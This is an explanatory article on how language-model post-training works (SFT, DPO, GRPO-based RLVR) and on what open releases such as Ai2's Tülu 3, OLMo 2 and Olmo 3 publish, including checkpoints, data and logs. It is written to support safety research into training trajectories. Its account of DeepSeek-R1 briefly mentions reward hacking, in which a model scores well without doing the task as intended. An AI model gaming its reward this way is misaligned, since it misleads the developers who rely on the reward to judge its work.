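# Open post-training pipelines that release intermediate checkpoints and logs

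## How post-training works and what a run leaves behind

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Developers train it in two broad phases. In pretraining, they adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts text from the web, papers and code well. The result is a base model, which can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training is all the later training that shapes how the model answers. It turns a base model into an assistant, or into a reasoning model that writes out its working before it answers.

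Most developers who publish anything publish only the final weights. A few also publish copies of the model saved during training, the training data and the records of the run. Outsiders can use these to investigate when a behaviour appeared and what the training rewarded at the time. Understanding the records requires knowing the three training methods that produce them, described below in their usual order.

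### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for the example answer and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to token $y_t$ after the prompt and the earlier tokens. The loss on one example is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

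A token the model gives a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one at 0.9 adds 0.11, so lowering the loss means making the example answer more probable. SFT uses whatever is in the example as the target, including bad answers and habits, and the examples often come from other models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which documents a model family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes SFT data with reasoning written by two outside models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

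Even the way the code adds up the loss changes the result. If one answer has 100 tokens and another has 900, averaging within each answer first makes a token in the short answer count nine times as much as a token in the long one, while summing over all tokens makes them count the same. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), which describes Ai2's earlier post-training recipe, traced a gap between its models and models trained with other code largely to this averaging, and switched to the sum.

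### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. A person or another language model can choose between them, as GPT-4o did for Tülu 3.

Older pipelines used such pairs in two steps. Developers first trained a separate reward model to score the chosen answer above the rejected one. They then used reinforcement learning to raise the language model's score, with a penalty for drifting away from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one step is enough. For any reward $r(x,y)$, the best model under that penalised objective has a known form:

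$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\right).$$

Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$, a sum over all possible answers, depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. What remains is a loss on the pair itself, with $y_c$ for the chosen answer and $y_r$ for the rejected one:

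$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model at the start of the stage, normally the SFT model. The number $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the new model close to the reference. When $\beta$ is large, a small shift away from the reference is enough to make the loss low. Tülu 3 uses a variant that divides each logarithm by the length of its answer to counter a bias towards long answers.

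A falling DPO loss shows that the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers has widened, but the chosen answers may still have become less likely. At the first step the model equals its reference, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 3. The loss falls to 0.47. It falls to the same value if the chosen answer's log-probability drops by 3 and the rejected answer's drops by 8. To tell the two cases apart, an outsider needs the separate log-probabilities in the training log, or checkpoints from which to compute them.

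In DPO, the contrast between the chosen and rejected answers can matter more than the quality of the chosen answer. Ettinger and colleagues ran further SFT on answers by Qwen 3 32B, an outside model, and the average over ten benchmarks dropped from 70.3 to 64.5. The average rose to 72.9 when they instead ran DPO, pairing Qwen 3 32B's answers with worse ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

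SFT and DPO use answers collected beforehand. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes the answers itself, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. A rollout is one complete answer sampled from the model, in training or in a test. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that comes from Tülu 3, a program called the verifier checks each answer and gives a fixed reward if it is correct and 0 otherwise. For arithmetic, the verifier extracts the final number and compares it with the known result. The term is now used a little more loosely, since Olmo 3's RL stage also includes chat prompts for which a language model gives a score between 0 and 1.

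Tülu 3 ran RLVR with an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, which trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops that network and scores each answer against others to the same prompt. The model produces a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and rollout $i$ gets the advantage

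$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Training then maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big\{\min\!\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\},$$

where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability now divided by its probability when the model sampled it. The clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability far in one update. The last term, the KL divergence, measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ again prices that distance.

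If three of eight rollouts for the prompt "What is 17 × 24?" are correct, the mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484.

| Rollout | Final answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 408 | 1 | +0.625 | +1.29 |
| 2 | 398 | 0 | −0.375 | −0.77 |
| 3 | 418 | 0 | −0.375 | −0.77 |
| 4 | 408 | 1 | +0.625 | +1.29 |
| 5 | 308 | 0 | −0.375 | −0.77 |
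| 6 | 428 | 0 | −0.375 | −0.77 |
| 7 | 408 | 1 | +0.625 | +1.29 |
| 8 | 384 | 0 | −0.375 | −0.77 |

The update makes every token of rollouts 1, 4 and 7 more likely and every token of the other five less likely. So if the correct rollouts happen to share a phrase that the wrong ones lack, GRPO makes that phrase more likely too, although nobody meant to reward it.

Suppose all eight rollouts end in 408. Every reward is 1, so the mean is 1 and every numerator is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, which is why implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) mentions. The advantages are then 0 instead of undefined. Eight wrong answers give the same zeros. In both cases, the prompt affects the weights only through the KL term, if the run keeps one. Ettinger and colleagues discard such groups and sample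 other prompts to refill the batch. For their 7B model (7 billion weights), they also removed, before training, the prompts that the starting model solved in more than five of eight tries.

Olmo 3 also omits the division by the standard deviation, so the fourth column of the table applies. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this division introduces a bias, because a group with nearly all answers right or nearly all wrong has a small standard deviation, which inflates its advantages. The division triples the advantages when one answer in eight is correct but only doubles them when four are.

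Some runs apply RL directly to a base model, with no SFT first. This approach is called zero RL, and the open replications of DeepSeek-R1 use it heavily.

*DeepSeekMath* expresses all these methods in one form, where each update raises or lowers the log-probabilities of tokens, scaled by a coefficient. In SFT the coefficient is always 1. In DPO it grows with how wrongly the model currently ranks the pair, and in GRPO it is the advantage plus a contribution from the KL term. The methods also differ in where the answers come from, which determines what an outsider needs to reconstruct a run. An SFT or DPO dataset exists before training starts, whereas in RLVR only the prompts do, and the model generates the rest of its training data during the run.

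### What a run can leave behind

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights at one point in training. A stage checkpoint is saved at the end of a stage, such as SFT or DPO. A step checkpoint is saved partway through a stage and named after the training step. Besides checkpoints, a run can leave five kinds of material.

| Artifact | What an outsider can find out with it | What stays closed without it |
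|---|---|---|
| Stage checkpoints | Which stage changed a behaviour | Whether the behaviour came from SFT, DPO, RLVR or the base model |
| Step checkpoints | When in the stage the change came, and whether it was sudden | Any rise and fall between the two ends of a stage |
| Optimizer state | How the run would have continued with different data or rewards | A faithful continuation from the middle of the run |
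| Data in training order | Which examples the model met just before a change | Whether the change follows particular examples |
| Configuration files | Which settings and random seed produced the run | Whether a failed re-run reflects a wrong setting or a fragile result |
| Training logs | How reward, answer length and loss moved at each step | Whether the behaviour moved together with the reward |
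| Rollouts with their rewards | Which answers the verifier paid for | Whether it paid for answers that its designers would have rejected |

Common training algorithms such as Adam keep an optimizer state, which holds running averages of past updates for each weight, and use it to size the next update. A run restarted from the weights alone begins with those averages empty, so its first steps differ from the ones the original run took from that point.

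Stage checkpoints are more complicated than the table suggests, because a published checkpoint may not be the last step of a single run. For the final RLVR runs of Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues evaluated the model every 100 steps (every 40 for the 70B model) and published a checkpoint from before the end of the run. They chose the 8B checkpoint by its scores on mathematics and instruction following. Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint for its reasoning model is a weighted average of two checkpoints from runs with different learning rates. Neither run produced the averaged model itself, so a curve drawn through step checkpoints need not end there.

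Settings and seeds matter more than one might expect. When Lambert and colleagues repeated the 70B SFT run with three random seeds, the average benchmark scores were 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6, so if an outsider re-runs that stage once and gets a score two points away, the seed alone could explain the difference. The five 8B runs differed by only 0.3 points. The logs also contain information that is hard to guess from a final score. In the 70B RLVR run, the KL divergence stayed well below 1 throughout, so the stage barely changed the model, which Lambert and colleagues suspect was due to the low learning rate.

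Rollouts are probably the hardest item in the table to recover later. Sampling from the step checkpoints produces new answers, not the ones that shaped the weights. Olmo 3's training code makes exact regeneration even harder because it updates the weights while answers are being generated, so different parts of one rollout can come from different versions of the model. Rollouts are also bulky, averaging more than 10,000 tokens each for Olmo 3's reasoning models.

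### Open weights and fully open releases

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one released with its complete weights and tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), a description of the architecture and enough code to run it. Researchers can run any test on the finished model, but they can't see how it was made. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reserves "open source" for models released with their whole production workflow, including training data and source code. It criticizes "open-washing", in which developers take credit for openness they don't provide. Ettinger and colleagues use "fully open" for releases that include the data, code and intermediate checkpoints of every stage.

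Formal standards require less. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for grading releases, requires the final weights and optimizer state but only recommends checkpoints from key intermediate stages, so a release can meet the standard without including any intermediate checkpoints. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a convening at Columbia, lists intermediate checkpoints as a separate artifact, useful for research on training dynamics.

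The practice of publishing intermediate checkpoints and logs developed in pretraining. *LLM360* (2023) set out to release all the intermediate checkpoints a project saves, with optimizer states, data chunks and metrics. Its successor, *LLM360 K2* (2025), came with 140 intermediate checkpoints of a 65B model, the exact data sequence divided into one chunk per checkpoint, and the training, evaluation and system logs. This standard is harder to meet in post-training, which has more stages and, in RLVR, uses data that the model generates during the run. Whether a pipeline is "fully open" also depends on whether the base model is counted. Tülu 3 publishes its post-training data and code, but it builds on Llama 3.1, whose pretraining data Meta keeps closed.

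### What a series of checkpoints adds

If a safety researcher finds a worrying behaviour in a finished model, a series of checkpoints shows when it appeared and which training signal was active at the time. A trajectory study measures a property at several points in training to find when it changes.

Ai2's final Tülu 3 8B model averages 85.5 on six safety tests, against 75.2 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which was built on the same base model. The stage checkpoints show a decline that the final scores don't. Tülu 3's average was 93.1 after SFT, 87.2 after DPO and 85.5 after RLVR. Most of the safety training happened in the first stage, and the later stages reversed some of its gains.

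DPO and RLVR don't necessarily weaken safety training. Olmo 3's 7B reasoning model went through the same three methods in the same order, and its score on Ai2's later safety evaluation rose from 65.8 to 67.7 to 70.7. The two projects used different base models, data and rewards, and any of these could explain why their scores moved in opposite directions. Knowing the stage at which a score changed narrows the search for a cause, but to find it, a researcher has to look at what the stage contained or rerun it with one component changed.

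## What Ai2 releases: Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3

An outsider needs the data, code and preferably logs from a post-training stage to find out what it contained. Developers rarely publish these for competitive models. On 20 November 2024, Lambert and colleagues found that none of the top 50 models on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard had public post-training data. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, has since released three model families with material from each stage. Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama base models. OLMo 2 applies much the same recipe to base models that Ai2 pretrained itself, and Olmo 3 adds models that reason at length before they answer.

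### Tülu 3: open post-training on a closed base

Lambert and colleagues post-trained Llama 3.1 at 8B, 70B and 405B. For the 8B and 70B models, they released checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR. They also released an 8B reward model. Ai2's *Welcome to Open Instruct*, the documentation for the training code, lists this reward model for both sizes.

Ai2 releases the SFT data as a single mixture and also offers four parts of it separately: instruction following, two levels of mathematics, and Python code. The preference data has separate versions for the 8B and 70B models, probably because some of the answers in it come from the Tülu 3 SFT models themselves. For RLVR, Ai2 published a mixed set of prompts and separate sets for grade-school mathematics, competition mathematics, and instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Researchers can use the separate sets to rerun the RL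 stage on one type of reward and see which of the final model's behaviors reappear.

In February 2025, Ai2 added Tülu 3.1 8B, which was trained with GRPO instead of the proximal policy optimization used for the original. The documentation lists both models under the same SFT and DPO checkpoints, so researchers can compare two versions of the final RLVR stage. Ai2 reports that the newer model scores higher on almost all of its evaluations. This difference can be attributed to the algorithm only if the other settings match, so a researcher would need to check the two configurations first.

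The 405B release is harder to use for comparing training stages because it is unclear which stage the final weights come from. Lambert and colleagues list two post-trained 405B checkpoints, one from SFT and a final model labelled as DPO, but they report separate scores for SFT, DPO and RLVR. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, those scores are 63.4, 59.9 and 67.3, respectively. Running MATH on the final weights should show which stage produced them.

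Llama's closed pretraining data limits what anyone can learn from any of the three sizes. Ai2 could search its own post-training data for benchmark questions and remove them, but it couldn't do the same for Meta's data. Similarly, if the SFT model refuses a harmless request, a researcher can search Ai2's examples for similar refusals and test whether the Llama base model already tends to refuse. If it does, nobody outside Meta can look for the pretraining text that caused this.

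Tülu 3's safety scores may be somewhat higher than they would be on fresh tests, because Ai2 could see the results of all its safety tests while designing the recipe. Lambert and colleagues divided their benchmarks into a development set, which guided their decisions, and an unseen set, whose scores they did not look at while developing the models. Safety was the only skill with no benchmark in the unseen set.

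### OLMo 2: the same recipe on an open base

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes base models at 7B, 13B and 32B with public pretraining data, training code, logs and thousands of intermediate checkpoints. Ai2 post-trained these models with the Tülu 3 recipe, changing it mainly by favouring data with permissive licences and extending RLVR to several stages. Each size has its own SFT and DPO data. Open Instruct's documentation lists SFT, DPO and final checkpoints for the 7B and 13B models, which share a reward model.

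Very few of those thousands of checkpoints come from post-training. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used all seven released checkpoints of the 7B Instruct model: steps 60, 120, 180, 240, 300 and 360, and the final model. The base model's checkpoints run up to step 928,646. The seven belong to the model produced by RLVR, so the step numbers presumably count RLVR updates, starting from the separate DPO checkpoint.

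At each checkpoint, they gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "I love", and compared the probability of a grammatical ending ("books.") with that of an ungrammatical one ("book."). The preference for the grammatical ending grew during pretraining and then levelled off. It hardly changed across the seven Instruct checkpoints, which isn't surprising, since rewards for correct mathematics depend little on grammar.

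Six evenly spaced checkpoints can reveal a gradual trend, but they would miss a behaviour that appears and disappears within 60 steps. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues had a similar problem with pretraining checkpoints. In Pythia, an older suite of research models, the preference for grammatical endings began to grow before the models had trained on 100 million tokens. Olmo 3's 7B base model trains on about 4 million tokens per step, so it would reach that point at around step 25. The first checkpoint the researchers used after step 0 was from step 1,000, so they could see that the model had learned the grammar but not when it started to.

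Researchers can trace OLMo 2 from its Instruct model back into pretraining, but not along a single training run, because post-training started from weights averaged over several runs. Walsh and colleagues finished pretraining with a short phase on higher-quality data, called mid-training. For the 7B model, they ran this phase three times with the data in different orders and averaged the resulting weights. For the 13B and 32B models, they averaged four runs.

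The base model has already seen instructions, because Ai2 drew part of the mid-training mix from a 17-billion-token collection of instruction examples. If the base model already follows requests or adopts an assistant's tone, that collection is one place researchers can look for the reason. They have no comparable collection to examine for Llama.

### Olmo 3: two branches and the Dolci data

Ettinger and colleagues present Olmo 3 as a release of the whole "model flow", meaning "every stage, checkpoint, data point, and dependency used to build it". They trained base models at 7B and 32B and developed two main branches from each. The Think models are reasoning models, while the Instruct models answer directly and can call outside tools. Both branches go through SFT, DPO and RLVR. A third branch, RL-Zero, applies RL directly to the 7B base model.

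Ai2 calls the post-training datasets Dolci. Each branch has separate Dolci sets for SFT, DPO and RL, and the Think sets come in 7B and 32B versions.

| Stage | Dolci Think | Dolci Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Examples with long written reasoning, on mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat | Direct answers, with added examples of calling tools |
| DPO | Pairs with a clear difference in quality between the chosen and rejected answers | Similar pairs, plus conversations of several turns and pairs selected to encourage short answers |
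| RL | Hard prompts, both with and without answers that a program can check | Prompts for refining core skills while keeping answers short |

The Think and Instruct branches are useful for studying how reasoning affects behaviour because they come from the same base models and go through the same sequence of methods. But their data differs at every stage, so if a Think model's answers conceal something that its Instruct counterpart's answers disclose, the cause could be the reasoning or the particular examples in one of the Dolci sets.

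Dolci's openness is also limited, because other developers' models generated much of it. Nathan Lambert, a member of the Olmo team, writes in his newsletter Interconnects that both recipes are distilled from a range of leading models, some open and some closed. The Think SFT set also builds on earlier public collections, including OpenThoughts3, Nvidia's Nemotron post-training data and Prime Intellect's SYNTHETIC-2. An outsider can read every example and find the ones that show a given behavior, but usually cannot trace why the model that generated them behaved that way, because that model's training data is closed.

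As with OLMo 2, some training that looks like post-training happened earlier. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and reasoning traces into the mid-training mix to prepare the model for the later stages. If a trajectory study finds that the base model already reasons step by step, that ability may not have come from ordinary web text. Researchers can check the mid-training mix for possible sources because it is public.

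Re-running the pipeline takes two codebases. OLMo-core handles everything from pretraining to SFT, and Open Instruct handles DPO and RL.

### What each stage did to the scores

Ai2 publishes benchmark scores for each stage, which are the simplest trajectories available. The table below shows these scores for the 32B Think model. The first three score columns come from *Olmo-3-32B-Think-DPO*, the model card for the DPO checkpoint. The last column comes from the paper and is for Olmo 3.1, which Ai2 made by continuing the RL run.

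| Benchmark | What it tests | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR (Olmo 3) | After longer RLVR (Olmo 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| ZebraLogic | Logic puzzles | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 | Programming | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval | Instructions that a program can check | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
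| IFBench | The same, with less familiar instructions | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| PopQA | Recall of facts, many of them obscure | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Chat answers, with a language model as judge | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

The model card and the paper list the same scores for other developers' models that appear in both, such as Qwen 3 32B, which suggests that Ai2 tested all four checkpoints the same way.

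DPO produced the largest gain in chat quality, 9.5 points on AlpacaEval 2, and a large gain in programming, but made the model slightly worse at following checkable instructions. RLVR, whose verifiers reward instruction following among other things, more than made up for that loss. It also reversed about half of the gain in chat quality and all of the gain in factual recall. Ai2's average safety score rose across the three stages, from 64.8 to 65.3 to 68.8.

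Tülu 3 405B showed a similar pattern. Its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 30.4 to 49.8 with DPO, then only to 51.4 with RLVR, while its MATH score fell with DPO and recovered with RLVR. The two models have different bases, sizes and data, so their agreement is modest evidence that the pattern comes from the methods. DPO seems mostly to improve results graded by a judge's preference, and RLVR mostly those a program can check. The pattern does not hold exactly, since AlpacaEval 2 rose slightly during RLVR in Tülu 3 405B but fell in the other model.

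Final scores alone would not show most of this. Olmo 3.1 scores 69.1 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, the same as after SFT, but during DPO and RL the score rose by 9.5 points and then fell by the same amount.

### How Olmo 3 became Olmo 3.1

Ettinger and colleagues released Olmo 3 on 20 November 2025. The final RL runs for the 32B Think model had taken about five days, including at least a day lost to technical problems. After the release, they resumed their best run and trained for another 21 days, with more passes over the same Dolci Think RL data. They released the result in December as Olmo 3.1 Think 32B.

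Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1 provide a natural experiment on the amount of RL. They share a base model, SFT and DPO stages, and an RL dataset, and differ mainly in how much RL they received. Differences between an SFT checkpoint and a DPO checkpoint are harder to attribute, because the data, the training objective and the source of the answers all change together. A researcher who suspects that RL strengthens some behaviour can measure it in the DPO checkpoint, Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1. If RL is responsible, the behaviour should usually grow from the DPO checkpoint to Olmo 3, then keep growing or level off by Olmo 3.1.

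The benchmark scores include examples of both. IFBench rose by 13.2 points in the first part of the run and by 20.5 in the second, so the model was still learning to follow unfamiliar instructions when Ai2 first stopped training. LiveCodeBench rose by 1.6 points and then stayed level. AlpacaEval 2 fell by 4.4 points and then by another 5.1. Two falls in a row suggest that this RL run was steadily making the judge less likely to prefer the model's chat answers, whereas a single fall might be noise or a quirk of the checkpoint Ai2 picked.

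Ai2's announcement of Olmo 3.1 covers only the improvements. Ettinger and colleagues report gains of more than 5 points on AIME, more than 4 on ZebraLogic and IFEval, and more than 20 on IFBench. The published scores support these figures, except that AIME rose by 5.6 points on the 2025 problems but only 3.8 on the 2024 problems. They also mention stronger coding, but none of the three coding benchmarks in the paper's overview changed by more than 0.3 points.

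Ai2 extended only one run, its best. A run that had gone badly might have developed differently, and a single run can't show how much the outcome depends on the random seed. The later passes also reuse prompts, so the effect of more RL is hard to separate from the effect of repetition. Repeating the extra training on fresh prompts would be a stronger test, and outsiders could in principle do this from the released weights.

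The 3.1 version number can mislead because it covers models with different histories. Ai2 made Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B by applying the 7B Instruct recipe to the 32B base model, which had no Instruct version at the November release. Only the Think 32B pair allows the before-and-after comparison described here.

### What is in the releases and what is missing

The next table counts the post-trained checkpoints that Ai2 names in its papers, documentation and model cards, plus the step checkpoints that Shirin Abkenar and colleagues found for OLMo 2. The count for Olmo 3 is incomplete. A repository on Hugging Face, which hosts the weights, can also hold step checkpoints as "revisions" (alternative versions of the same model), and the model card includes code that lists them.

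| Model | Stage | Named checkpoints | Training data | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B and 70B | SFT | One per size | One mixture | None listed |
| | DPO | One per size | One mixture per size | None listed |
| | RLVR | One at 70B, two at 8B counting Tülu 3.1 | Prompts, mixed and by task | None listed |
| Tülu 3 405B | All | One SFT and one final | No separate preference mixture listed | None listed |
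| OLMo 2 7B and 13B | SFT | One per size | One set per size | Linked by model size |
| | DPO | One per size | One set per size | Linked by model size |
| | RLVR | 7B: steps 60 to 360, every 60 steps, and the final model; 13B: final model | Prompts | Linked by model size |
| OLMo 2 32B | All | Final model | SFT and DPO sets, RLVR prompts | Linked by model size |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B and 32B | SFT | One per size | Dolci Think SFT, one set per size | Linked for both sizes |
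| | DPO | One per size | Dolci Think DPO, one set per size | Linked for both sizes |
| | RLVR | One at 7B, two at 32B counting Olmo 3.1 | Dolci Think RL, one set per size | Linked for both sizes |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | All | One per stage | Dolci Instruct SFT, DPO and RL | Linked |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | All | Final model | Dolci Instruct SFT, DPO and RL | Linked |

The most important omission is the rollouts, which none of the three papers lists among its released material. Outsiders therefore have the RL prompts but can't read the answers that earned the rewards. Ettinger and colleagues come close to claiming that they released everything, and by their own definition the missing rollouts are the largest exception.

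DPO is the least covered stage. Ai2 names only one DPO checkpoint for each Think size and for the 7B Instruct model, so outsiders can't see when during the stage a change happened. This matters because several scores changed more during DPO than during the first part of RLVR.

Outsiders also see mainly the runs that Ai2 kept. For the 32B Think model, Ettinger and colleagues ran SFT at four learning rates in parallel and chose among the results. They also swept over learning rates for DPO. The release names one SFT model and one DPO model. If the other runs were public, researchers could check whether a behaviour found in the released model appears at every learning rate or in only one run, without training anything themselves.

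The paper links logs for the base, Think and Instruct models at both sizes, but readers could miss them because Ai2's model card for the 32B DPO checkpoint still lists "logs (coming soon)". The card also gives the paper's location as "TBD", so Ai2 most likely wrote it at release and has not fully updated it since.

The same card has a more serious problem for anyone tracing a behaviour to its training data. In describing the training stages, Ai2 names the 7B versions of the Dolci Think datasets, although the model has 32B parameters and the paper lists separate 32B versions. Ai2 probably copied the text from the smaller model's card. A researcher who followed it could search the wrong dataset, fail to find an example and conclude that the behaviour came from somewhere else.

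### Releases since Olmo 3

Ai2 has continued to pretrain new models from scratch in 2026, although neither of the two later families described here includes a model larger than 7B. In March, Ai2 (2026) released Olmo Hybrid, a 7B family that combines standard attention layers with recurrent layers. It matches Olmo 3's accuracy on a common knowledge test after training on 49% fewer tokens.

Olmo Hybrid's post-training is incomplete. Ai2's model card, *OLMo Hybrid 7B*, lists a Think model after SFT and an Instruct model after SFT and after DPO. The RLVR entries are blank, and logs are again listed as "coming soon". Interconnects' newsletter post on the release, *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, describes the three post-trained checkpoints as experimental. Researchers can still compare them with the matching Olmo 3 checkpoints to see whether a behaviour depends on the architecture,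 as long as they also check for differences in the training data.

Olmicro, from 30 November 2026, has far more checkpoints, but all come from before post-training. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes five base models from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints in total. Ai2 saved one every 1,000 steps, or every 5,000 steps during the final long-context phase for the four smaller models. Ai2 also released the logs, and the saved training states include the optimizer state, according to a summary by the Korean PyTorch community (PyTorchKR, *Olmicro*, 2026).

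Ai2 post-trained these models in its own experiments, and the 2.7B model reached 77.3% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 35% on AIME 2026. But PyTorchKR points out that the release contains neither the post-trained models nor the post-training code, so a safety researcher who wants a post-training trajectory for Olmicro will have to run the post-training themselves.

Olmicro may be well suited to that. Each phase of its base-model training ends with the learning rate at zero, and the next phase loads only the weights and starts with a fresh optimizer, whereas Olmo 3 carries the optimizer state through all three phases in one continuous run. Researchers can therefore start mid-training from any Olmicro pretraining checkpoint, as Ai2 did from the final one. They could vary the amount of pretraining, apply the same post-training each time and see whether the outcome changes. Results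 from models this small may not carry over to a 32B reasoning model.

A day later, Ai2 released DR Tulu 2, a 4B "deep research" agent that answers questions by repeatedly searching for documents and reading them. *Introducing DR Tulu 2* lists the weights, method, training infrastructure and simulated search environments as part of the release. The list does not include intermediate checkpoints or training logs, so DR Tulu 2 offers less than Olmo 3 for studying training trajectories.

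The environments, however, let others re-run the training with the same documents, which most agent releases do not allow. Agents like this one usually train on the live web through commercial search services, and a single run can involve about 10 million searches. Nobody can repeat such a run exactly, because the web and the search rankings change. Ai2 instead collected the pages in advance and served them locally during training. The environment plays much the same role for an agent as the prompts and verifier do in RLVR. Even with the environment published, the original rollouts would still be missing.

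### Other open developers

Other developers also publish more than final weights. Ettinger and colleagues count Stanford's Marin, the Swiss model Apertus and LLM360's K2-V2 as fully open. Of the fully open post-trained models in their comparison, only K2-V2 comes near Olmo 3.1 Think in reasoning. The 70B K2-V2 Instruct scores 78.4 on AIME 2024, against 80.6 for Olmo 3.1 Think and 0.3 for the 70B Apertus Instruct. Apertus is therefore of little use for studying how models learn to reason at length. Ettinger and colleagues class Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B as an open-weight model, although Nvidia has published post-training data that Ai2 used in Dolci.

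These shared ingredients matter when researchers try to confirm a finding on a second model. Hugging Face trained its small model SmolLM3 with a DPO method very similar to Olmo 3's, using answers from the same two Qwen 3 models. If the same odd behaviour appeared after DPO in both SmolLM3 and Olmo 3, it could be a general effect of DPO, or both models could have picked it up from Qwen. Repeating the experiment on a model with preference data from another source would help distinguish the two explanations.

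## What the open replications of DeepSeek-R1 release, and what their logs show

Ai2 designed its own recipes and could decide from the start what to publish. The groups in this section set out to reproduce a recipe that its developer had published only in part. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, together with several smaller models and R1-Zero, an experiment in zero RL. It published the weights and a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), but not the training code, the training data, the step checkpoints or the logs behind the paper's curves. Within days, others were trying to reproduce the recipe with much smaller models.

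### What DeepSeek published

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, using GRPO on mathematics, coding and logic problems. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning between prescribed tags. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models because it had seen them lead to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended.

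A later revision of the paper also gives the training settings. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. That comes to about 5.3 million answers, and readers can see a few of them. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Two other observations about R1-Zero attracted as much attention as its scores. Its answers grew steadily longer, although the reward did not depend on length, and at some point it suddenly began to use the word "wait" more often while reconsidering its work. DeepSeek called the second change an "aha moment" and took it as a sign that RL can lead a model to problem-solving strategies that nobody taught it. Outsiders can check this only if they know how often the base model already reconsidered its work and have answers from before and after the change.

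### TinyZero: the experiment as a number game

*TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduced the experiment to multiplication and the game Countdown, in which a player combines a few given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. Given the numbers 4, 9 and 25 and the target 61, a model might try 4 + 9 + 25 = 38, which is too low, then 25 × 4 − 9 = 91, which is too high, and finally 4 × 9 + 25 = 61.

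Suppose the verifier gives 1 if the final equation uses each number once and equals 61, and 0 otherwise. The rollout above gets 1, as does one that writes 4 × 9 + 25 straight away. A rollout that stops at 91 gets 0. The verifier scores only the final equation, so it doesn't directly reward checking. But a model that tests its guesses and discards the bad ones will be right more often, so RL can still strengthen the habit.

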